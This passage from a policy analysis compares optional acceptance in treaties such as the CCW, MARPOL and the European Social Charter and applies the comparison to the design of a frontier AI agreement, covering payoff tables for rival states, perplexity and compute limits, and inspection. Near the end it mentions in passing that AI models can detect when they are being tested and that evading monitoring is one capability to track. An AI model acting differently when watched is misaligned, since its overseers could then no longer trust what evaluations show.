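| European Social Charter (revised 1996) | General aims | At least six of nine core articles, and 16 of 31 articles or 63 of 98 paragraphs in all |
| MARPOL (1973, changed in 1978) | Annexes on oil and on bulk chemicals | Any of the other annexes |

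The Barcelona Convention, four years older than the CCW, is the most similar to it in form. It began with a protocol on dumping waste at sea and another on emergencies such as oil spills. States had to join at least one, so two members could have had no protocol in common, but in practice most states joined both at once. All 21 coastal states and the European Union are now parties to the Convention, and nearly all of them have accepted the early protocols, including those added later on pollution from land and on protected areas.

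Acceptance of newer and costlier protocols grew much more slowly. A 1994 protocol on offshore oil and gas needed only six ratifications to enter into force but did not get the sixth until 2011. A 1996 protocol on the movement of hazardous waste did not enter into force until 2008. Fewer than half of the parties have accepted either. The one-protocol minimum did not push states to accept them, because every early member had already met it.

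Full membership did not clean up the Mediterranean either. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) called the wider Mediterranean programme "an embarrassing failure" and argued that its members had reached consensus by removing any meaningful restrictions on dumping. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) quotes the passage to illustrate the view it tests. The weakness the passage describes was in the texts, so a package of the same texts would have been just as shallow.

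Convention 102 of the International Labour Organization (ILO) sets minimum standards for nine branches of social security, such as medical care, maternity benefit and old-age pensions. A state must accept at least three, including one that covers unemployment, old age, injury at work, invalidity or the death of a family's earner. The CCW also sets a minimum, but a state can meet it with any combination of protocols.

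More than 60 of the ILO's 187 members have ratified Convention 102, up from about 40 in 2000. Germany accepted all nine branches, the United Kingdom six and Japan four. States can add branches later, but few seem to have done so, and most of the growth has come from new members. A state's total can also fall as its commitments deepen, because part of Convention 102 may stop applying to a state that ratifies one of the ILO's stricter conventions on the same branch.

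The European Social Charter, which covers rights such as fair pay, housing and social assistance, has the most elaborate rule. Each state must accept most of a core group of articles, as well as a minimum number of provisions from the whole text. Under the original 1961 version, a state had to accept at least five of the seven core articles and a total of at least ten articles or 45 numbered paragraphs. The 1996 revision added rights and raised all of these numbers, whereas the CCW's minimum has never risen.

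Forty-two of the Council of Europe's 46 members have joined either the original or the revised European Social Charter. France and Spain have accepted all 98 paragraphs of the revised text, but many states have left out its right to housing, which could require heavy public spending. Some states, including Belgium and Estonia, accepted several more provisions years after joining. The Charter's supervisors regularly ask governments about the provisions they have not accepted, a procedure that the CCW lacks. This may encourage states to accept more, though few additions have been made and the same governments might have made them anyway.

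The Barcelona Convention and the Social Charter also prevent a state from falling below the minimum after it joins. A party that leaves its last Barcelona protocol automatically leaves the Convention, and a state may drop provisions of the Charter only if it still meets the minimum. The CCW's drafters could have copied either rule.

Unlike a limit on weapons, a right to maternity benefit has much the same value to a government whatever its neighbours do. So even if optional acceptance worked well in Council of Europe or ILO treaties, that would be weak evidence that it works for arms.

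### MARPOL and the compulsory annexes

MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, is the most useful of these cases because states changed its rules after few had ratified it. Under the 1973 text, every member had to accept Annex I, on oil, and Annex II, on liquid chemicals carried in bulk, but could decline the annexes on packaged goods, sewage and garbage. To enter into force, the treaty needed ratification by fifteen states that together had half of the world's merchant shipping. By 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified, and together they had less than 1% of that shipping.

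Annex II caused much of the difficulty, because ships and ports needed expensive equipment to comply with it. In 1978 governments agreed on a protocol that absorbed the original treaty and let members put off Annex II for three years after entry into force. The combined treaty took effect in October 1983. States kept the annex compulsory but gave themselves more time to comply, much as parties to the amended Protocol II could postpone its standards for mines.

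This is some of the better evidence that easing a compulsory core can rescue a treaty, because the states involved and most of the treaty's text stayed the same. But a series of tanker accidents in the winter of 1976–77 had also made governments more eager to act, and nobody can separate the effect of the accidents from that of the delay.

Of the roughly 160 states in MARPOL, around 150 have accepted each of the three original optional annexes. This took time, however. The garbage annex entered into force in 1988, the packaged goods annex in 1992 and the sewage annex only in 2003. The United States, which helped to create the treaty, has never accepted the sewage annex. Just over 100 states have accepted a sixth annex, on air pollution, but ships registered in those states make up nearly all of the world's tonnage. For this annex, as for the CCW, the number of states is a poor measure of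 how much of the relevant activity the rules cover.

MARPOL differs from the CCW in two ways that should raise acceptance. A state joining MARPOL is bound by the original optional annexes unless it declares otherwise, whereas a state joining the CCW must name each protocol it wants. MARPOL parties also apply the rules to foreign ships in their ports and give ships from non-parties no better treatment, so a shipowner gains little from registering in a country outside the treaty. CCW parties have no comparable way to apply their rules to non-parties.

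### What the statistical studies measured

Bernauer and colleagues looked for a trade-off across 211 environmental treaties and protocols that any state could join. They recorded whether each text had features such as numerical targets or monitoring provisions, and counted its ratifications up to 2006. They controlled statistically for each agreement's subject and how long it had been open.

| Feature of the agreement | Estimated effect on ratifications | Statistically significant? |
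|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Aid for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Aid for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

Numerical targets fit the trade-off between depth and membership, but monitoring and enforcement, the other two features meant to make a treaty more demanding, do not. The study concludes that governments need not weaken a treaty to attract members, and that aid and procedures for settling disputes can help attract them. Aid could partly explain the mine ban's wide membership, since its parties promise to help one another with clearance.

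The enforcement result may mean less than it seems. Bernauer and colleagues could code only whether a provision existed, and they acknowledge that most enforcement clauses in environmental treaties may be little more than nominal. A clause that no state expects to be used will not deter states from joining. The estimate for aid to developing countries, more than a sevenfold increase, is also too large to take at face value. Negotiators are more likely to include such aid when they want a treaty to have members all over the world, and that aim may explain both the aid and the ratifications.

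Such figures can easily mislead about the effect of depth. The study's model predicts 118 ratifications for the 1992 climate convention and 64 for the stricter Kyoto Protocol. The estimates for the features in which the two treaties differ (targets, enforcement and the type of secretariat) nearly cancel out: 0.70 × 1.06 × 1.28 is about 0.95, a difference of 5%. Almost all the rest of the gap arises because Kyoto had been open to members for only a little more than half as long.

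The model predicts 56 ratifications for MARPOL, but the dataset has 26. More than 100 states were applying MARPOL by 2006, but most had joined through the 1978 protocol, so the figure of 26 must refer to the 1973 text alone. The researchers repeated their analysis without protocols, leaving 143 treaties, but neither analysis treats a convention and its protocols as a single agreement from which states choose parts.

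That matters for optional acceptance, which the study did not test. If the CCW were in such a dataset, each of its protocols would appear as a separate treaty with its own number of ratifications. Researchers could learn whether stricter protocols attract fewer states, but not whether the right to refuse them had brought more states into the Convention.

Later research has not settled the question. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, the paper on world trade, reports that only a few studies compare different agreements in this way and that they find little support for a trade-off, citing Slapin and Gray (2014) and Bernauer and colleagues. It notes that Gilligan would predict this result when members can set their policies at different levels.

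Bernauer and colleagues cite several studies of individual governments which found that countries are less likely to ratify treaties on trade, human rights, the environment or security if they would have to change their behaviour. These results can be reconciled with the treaty totals, because a strict agreement can attract many states that already meet its standards while the few that fall far short stay away. That is roughly what happened with mines. They also cite studies finding that more countries ratify treaties with escape clauses and similar flexibility. This is encouraging for optional acceptance, although an optional protocol lets a state refuse a rule altogether, whereas an escape clause lets it suspend the rule in a crisis.

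All these comparisons are weakened because states choose both the design of a treaty and whether to join it. Negotiators are most likely to make parts of a treaty optional when they expect resistance. Suppose they write package treaties for easy problems, which attract 100 members each, and treaties with optional parts for hard problems, which attract 70. The optional parts would appear to reduce membership by 30. But if a package treaty on a hard problem would have attracted only 40 members, the optional parts increased membership by 30.

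The bias can also run the other way for depth. Enthusiastic governments may write strict packages, join them and then comply. A researcher who compared these governments with members of the CCW would credit the package for results that came from their earlier enthusiasm. Controlling for a treaty's subject removes only part of this problem, because states can differ greatly over a single weapon, as they have over mines and cluster munitions.

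A better test would follow the same states through a change in the rule for joining, such as MARPOL's in 1978. The CCW has never changed its own rule. The nearest equivalent is the increase from three protocols to four and then five, while the minimum number a state had to accept stayed the same. States could then join by accepting a smaller share of the protocols. More of the new parties accepted only some of them, but by then most of the states eager to join had already done so.

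## What optional acceptance would mean for a frontier AI agreement

No treaty yet limits frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The only binding treaty on AI lets each party choose how to cover private companies, which build most of these models.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, negotiated its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence over about two years, starting in spring 2022. According to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), states outside Europe can join the organisation's treaties, and some took part in the negotiations.

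Article 3(1) of the Council of Europe's text sets stricter rules for governments than for companies. Each party must apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by companies acting for them. For all other private activity, a party need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose, and declare how it will do so. It can apply the main chapters to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures".

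| Party | Date of declaration | How it will cover private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Apply the main chapters |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | Take other appropriate measures |
| European Union | 15 May 2026 | Apply the main chapters through its own AI Act |

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* includes the declarations. In October 2026 it listed 21 signatories, and eighteen of them, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, had made no declaration. China had not signed.

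Only the European Union had ratified the convention, a step the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union is not a member, so at least three member states still have to ratify.

This choice is narrower than the one in the CCW, because no party may leave companies out altogether. But "other appropriate measures" has no stated minimum, so a government that wanted to do very little could choose that option. The European Union chose the more demanding option, but through a law it had already adopted in 2024, so ratifying probably changed little for companies in Europe.

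The convention also contains no duty aimed at general-purpose AI. Its rules on managing risk apply to AI systems in general, whatever their capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the twenty jurisdictions had negotiated or signed the convention without acquiring a duty aimed at general-purpose AI.

The AI convention's flexible terms have not brought quick ratification either. The CCW had twenty ratifications about 26 months after it opened for signature, but the AI convention had only the European Union's after 25 months. The comparison is rough, since that one ratification covers a market of 27 countries, but it suggests that flexible terms alone do not lead governments to ratify quickly.

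### Proposals for a frontier AI treaty

Some proposals would create a general treaty with separate parts, and others a single agreement with the same duties for every party.

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues propose a treaty with separate parts in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. A general convention would contain objectives, principles and governing bodies, and protocols would add specific rules. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of such proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) count nine possible protocols, which cover sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its global risks and making legitimate decisions about it.

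A state that joins a framework convention doesn't usually have to accept its protocols. The United States joined the United Nations climate convention in 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. If CIGI's convention followed this practice, a state could accept a protocol on sharing benefits and refuse one on risks.

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) prefer a hybrid, a framework convention that would cover a wide range of subjects but include specific obligations from the start on matters where states already agree. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the convention would also list the future protocols in advance, with deadlines for negotiating them. The agreed obligations would in effect form a compulsory core, though probably a weak one, because states tend to agree most readily on rules that require little of them.

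Two other proposals divide the work into parts. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends one framework instrument with annexes. Annexes can be compulsory or optional, and the shipping treaty MARPOL has both. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes separate institutions, including an international AI agency and an agreement on advanced chips. The agency would start with model evaluations and try out data centre inspections only in its fifth phase.

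Scholefield and colleagues propose a single treaty. Developers would need audits of their models, security and management once a training run passed a set amount of computing. National AI safety institutes could have a model's development paused if they judged its risks unacceptable. Cloud computing providers would report on their customers, and inspectors could visit data centres. Scholefield and colleagues mark none of these duties as optional and say that the United States and China would have to be parties.

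The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that argues for halting work towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The agreement would also restrict some AI research and ban clusters of more than 16 top-end chips outside monitored sites. The paper rejects partial membership because the agreement "must extend to all countries" to be effective, and it proposes sanctions against states that stay out.

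*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) deals more with how states would leave an agreement. Finke assumes that China and the NATO members agree to limit the computing used in training. After a fixed period, a new organisation would specify when to relax the limit, and a state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. Finke expects governments to want a plausible way out because they may change their minds about AI faster than about other subjects. States could then choose how long to stay, but not which duties to accept.

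### Which commitments depend on other states

Frontier AI commitments differ in how much one state's refusal reduces the value of the others' acceptance. Negotiators designing an agreement should give this difference more weight than how strict each part is.

| Part | Is it worth accepting alone? | What a rival's refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Yes | Makes reports and tests harder to compare |
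| Incident reporting | Mostly | Leaves a gap in the record |
| Model evaluations | Mostly, unless they can stop a model | Makes any delay more costly |
| Security of model weights | Yes | Leaves thieves an easier target |
| Inspection | No | Exposes one side's secrets for nothing in return |
| Limits on training or capability | No | Lets the rival move ahead |

Shared definitions place little burden on a state, and a regulator can use them even if other countries don't. But the other parts of the agreement would not work without them. Scholefield and colleagues note a disagreement over whether a computing threshold should count only the first stage of training or also later improvements and everyday use. Two states that accepted the same threshold but counted differently would have accepted different rules.

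A report of an AI incident can help every country whose companies use similar models, even if some countries publish nothing. A state that refused to report could still read the others' reports, which is unfair but does not make them less useful. The lack of reports from that state would be a serious gap if it hosted a leading developer.

Developers have also begun to disclose information without a treaty. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to bring in outside evaluators who would check safety practices and report incidents. But when OpenAI published internal measurements in November 2026, it acknowledged that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

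A government has its own reasons to test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Testing is more useful when other countries cooperate, since a safety institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country and would need other institutes' results for the rest. But under Scholefield and colleagues' treaty, a bad result could pause development. Testing would then work much like a limit on development, and a government whose rival did no testing would worry about falling behind.

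Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards. A state benefits from protecting its own companies' weights even if its rivals don't protect theirs. Keeping dangerous models from criminals depends more on the least careful state, because thieves need only one copy. It would hardly matter if a state with no advanced models refused a protocol on protecting weights.

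Inspection depends heavily on reciprocity. A state that opened its data centres could reveal commercial and military secrets, a risk that Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and would learn nothing about a rival that kept its own closed. Inspectors would also need a training limit to check against. Without one, they could count chips and confirm reports, but no amount of training would be a violation.

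Limits on training or capability depend the most on other states accepting them too. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The United States would then have lost its lead, with little gain in global safety.

States that joined the Ottawa Convention could clear their land of mines and destroy their stockpiles even though Russia and the United States did not join, and their own civilians were safer as a result. But a limit on frontier training would have almost no effect if the only states that accepted it were ones that train no frontier models.

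### Two rivals and a limit

An invented example shows why optional acceptance fails for a limit on training. Two rival states, Red and Blue, must each decide whether to accept the limit. Red's score comes first in each cell.

| | Blue accepts | Blue refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Red accepts | 3, 3 | −4, 5 |
| Red refuses | 5, −4 | 0, 0 |

Both states prefer a shared limit (a payoff of 3) to a race (a payoff of 0). But each does best if only the other slows down, and worst if it slows down alone.

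If Blue accepts, Red gets 5 by refusing and 3 by accepting. If Blue refuses, Red gets 0 by refusing and −4 by accepting. Refusing is better for Red either way, and the same holds for Blue, so both refuse and get 0. This is the prisoners' dilemma again, with a heavy loss for a state that accepts alone.

More trust would not solve the problem. If Red is 90% sure that Blue will accept, accepting is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 4 = 2.3 to Red on average, but refusing is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

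Now suppose that the limit binds nobody until both states have accepted it.

| | Blue accepts | Blue refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Red accepts | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Red refuses | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Under this condition, Red can no longer end up limited alone, which would be worth −4 to it, or race ahead while Blue keeps to the limit, which would be worth 5. If Red is 90% sure that Blue will accept, accepting is worth 2.7 and refusing is worth 0. At 10%, accepting is still worth 0.3.

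The condition does not guarantee agreement. If each state is certain that the other will refuse, neither gains by accepting, and a minor domestic problem, such as a fight in parliament, could keep both out. But a government that wants the shared limit can safely accept first.

A CCW protocol generally binds a party only in wars against states that have also accepted it. This reciprocity works for weapons because an army can follow different rules against different enemies. But once a country trains a stronger model for use against one rival, it has that model for every other purpose too. A limit on training therefore needs to take effect for the whole group at once, when a named set of states has accepted it.

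Delegates rejected such a condition in 1980, when Mongolia wanted the CCW to take effect only after the five permanent members of the Security Council had joined. The objection to giving a few states special status would arise again, and either rival could delay the limit or demand concessions for its signature. But there is less to lose by waiting than there was with the CCW, which did some good without the United States. A limit that bound only one AI rival could leave that rival worse off than having no limit. The condition could also apply to the limit alone, so that incident reporting and other parts of the agreement could start earlier.

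### Cheating after both accept

The condition solves the problem of joining, but compliance is still a problem because once the limit is in force, Red can get 5 by secretly breaking it while Blue keeps to it.

Suppose inspectors catch a violation with probability *q*, early enough that Blue also drops the limit and both states end up with 0. Cheating is then worth 5 × (1 − *q*) to Red on average, compared with 3 for complying, so Red does better by complying only if inspectors catch more than 40% of violations. If Red valued successful cheating at 15 because it thought a lead in AI would let it dominate Blue, inspectors would have to catch more than 80%.

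In Finke's pessimistic scenario, signatories have no technical means of halting one another's AI development, and a state complies mainly to protect its reputation. Reputation might be enough in the first case but probably not in the second. An optional limit and its inspection should therefore form a single part of the agreement. If they were separate options, a state could accept the limit and refuse the inspection that would make its acceptance believable.

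A state that leaves openly causes a milder version of the same problem. If Red withdraws, the limit should end for Blue when it ends for Red, so that Blue is not bound alone. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements that an earlier study examined. The CCW requires a year's notice, which a war can prolong. In an AI agreement, such a long notice period could be dangerous if a state outside the agreement were catching up quickly.

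### Whose acceptance matters most

The United States and China matter most because they lead in developing frontier models. In July 2026 Finke put the American lead over China at around seven months. The United States could therefore lose its lead within a year if a limit bound it alone, while a limit on China alone would not restrict the most advanced developers.

A count of parties would be even more misleading here than in the CCW. If a hundred states accepted the limit but China did not, the two states that matter most would have no obligations to each other under it. Incident reporting, by contrast, would improve with each additional country that has many AI users.

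An agreement between the two leaders would still not be enough for long. Finke cites 2026 figures on how fast a newcomer could build a frontier data centre, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity. The fastest build so far took around four months, and the fastest planned for a site drawing a gigawatt of power was twelve months. Finke bases the four-month notice period on these figures, because signatories would need time to respond if an outsider obtained enough chips.

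Scher and colleagues expect the next country to catch up with the United States and China in perhaps a couple of years. It would need thousands of specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. Taiwan and the Netherlands are crucial to making those chips, so they could matter more to a training limit than many larger countries. Their cooperation on export controls might be more valuable than their own acceptance of the limit.

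It would probably be better for the limit to take effect once the United States and China had accepted it and the main chip-making states were cooperating. Requiring every potential developer to accept it first would make it too easy to block. Other states could join later, and would have less reason to refuse once they could not easily buy the chips.

### What a limit would measure

Even rivals willing to accept an agreement would need a number that means the same thing for both. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, publicly discussed what that number should be.

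On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score is better. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that GPT-3.5 had scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models were below 0.8. Pachocki did not propose a level or a starting date for the first limit, but he expected further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

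Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed the idea of shared measures and called the score an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises these drawbacks.

The score measures what a model learns from large amounts of text in pretraining, but not what it gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining score, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a better pretraining score than o3 but is less capable, at 137 compared with 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

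Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training to worsen the score without making the model worse. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

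Comparing developers is also difficult. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 80. If the first divides the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 125, their errors per token are 0.8 and 0.64. The lower figure would put the second model past Pachocki's window even though it is no more capable. Measuring error per character would remove this difference, but developers would still have to agree on the test text and keep it out of their training data.

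Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to dislike the measure, since a naive version would have restricted its models first. But OpenAI's own figures support Kaplan's main objection. Mowshowitz notes that the figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress.

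In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how much a cap on perplexity could slow AI progress by comparing models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behaved similarly, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect could be smaller, because developers would probably put more effort into methods the cap didn't restrict.

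Limits on computing have the advantage that governments can count chips and see data centres. But the proposals Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their first thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. A fixed threshold also becomes looser over time, because better methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural measure to build limits around.

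Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Using several measures would make a limit harder to evade but give governments more to dispute. Countries that had signed a limit would still lack a real agreement on it if they disputed the number.

Whatever measure states chose, they would have to revise it often. Scholefield and colleagues' review includes a proposal to revise computing thresholds every couple of months. The CCW's method of amendment left two versions of the landmine rules in force. Under the same method, Red could accept a stricter training limit while Blue kept the old one, and Red would again be restraining itself alone.

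A revised threshold should therefore bind all the states that accepted the original, or none of them. Scholefield and colleagues would let national safety institutes revise the threshold, and Scher and colleagues would keep the number of states needed for a change small. Governments may resist handing over that power, but if they had to ratify every revision, each new threshold would be out of date before it took effect.

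### Three rules for joining

Under the CCW's rule, a state could join an AI agreement by accepting at least two of its six parts. That would allow 57 combinations, and the easiest would be shared definitions and incident reporting. Two states could both join without accepting any of the same parts.

Raising the minimum to four would guarantee that any two parties had at least two parts in common. But a state could still accept definitions, reporting, evaluations and security while refusing both inspection and limits. No minimum below five would prevent this, because each part would count equally, whether it was an agreed vocabulary or a limit on training.

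With a compulsory core, the drafters would choose which parts every party had to accept, as the European Social Charter partly does. Definitions and incident reporting belong in the core because they place little burden on states and the other parts rely on them. Basic evaluations and security could be added if enough states agreed. Inspection and limits would form one optional part, which would take effect only after the United States and China had both accepted it.

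A package would require every state to accept all six parts. This would prevent states from choosing only the least demanding ones, but Red would still be limited alone if it ratified first and the treaty took effect without Blue. A package would therefore need the same condition about the two rivals, and incident reporting would then have to wait for agreement on limits.

A package could also help by giving members something valuable that outsiders could not have. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising incentives. Suppose such benefits are worth 3 to each member. If Blue accepts, Red now gets 6 by accepting and 5 by refusing, so it accepts. If Blue refuses, Red still prefers to refuse, because accepting alone gives −1. With benefits worth 5, Red accepts whatever Blue does. Other states probably could not offer the United States or China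 that much, since those two already have the most advanced AI. The incentive would work better on countries that need access to American or Chinese models or chips.

| Rule | Least a state can accept | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any two parts | Definitions and reporting | Each rival does better by refusing |
| Compulsory core, conditional limit | The core | Begins once both rivals accept |
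| Package without a condition | All six parts | May bind one rival alone |
| Package with a condition | All six parts | Begins once both rivals accept, and delays everything else until then |

The compulsory core seems the best of these, mainly because reporting and evaluation are worth having before anyone agrees on a limit. Governments could join early, learn to compare test results, and see whether the others reported honestly. That experience would help them negotiate inspections. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged path to their agreement, although they consider a full halt the only acceptable endpoint.

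Separate parts also make it easier to add rules as AI changes. A treaty written in 2022 would probably have missed much of what now worries developers, such as models that can detect when they are being tested. CCW parties have usually accepted protocols written after they joined, so members of an AI framework might readily accept later additions too. There is weaker evidence that they would accept a rule that requires them to give up as much as a limit on frontier AI would.

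States that accept only the core of a frontier AI agreement may never accept the rest. More than half of the states that joined the CCW with only some of its protocols have never added any of the others, and the United States took almost fourteen years to add any. A delay that long would make a limit on frontier AI useless, and in the meantime a government that had accepted only the core could use its membership to deflect criticism.

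Drafters could reduce this risk by setting a date for talks on inspection and limits, and by requiring states that still refused to explain their refusal every year. They should also let the states willing to accept a limit write it without the consent of the rest. Otherwise a government could join for the less demanding parts and use its seat to block the limit, much as Russia blocked negotiations on autonomous weapons. Letting willing states proceed alone would not help if the United States or China refused, because a limit needs both countries.
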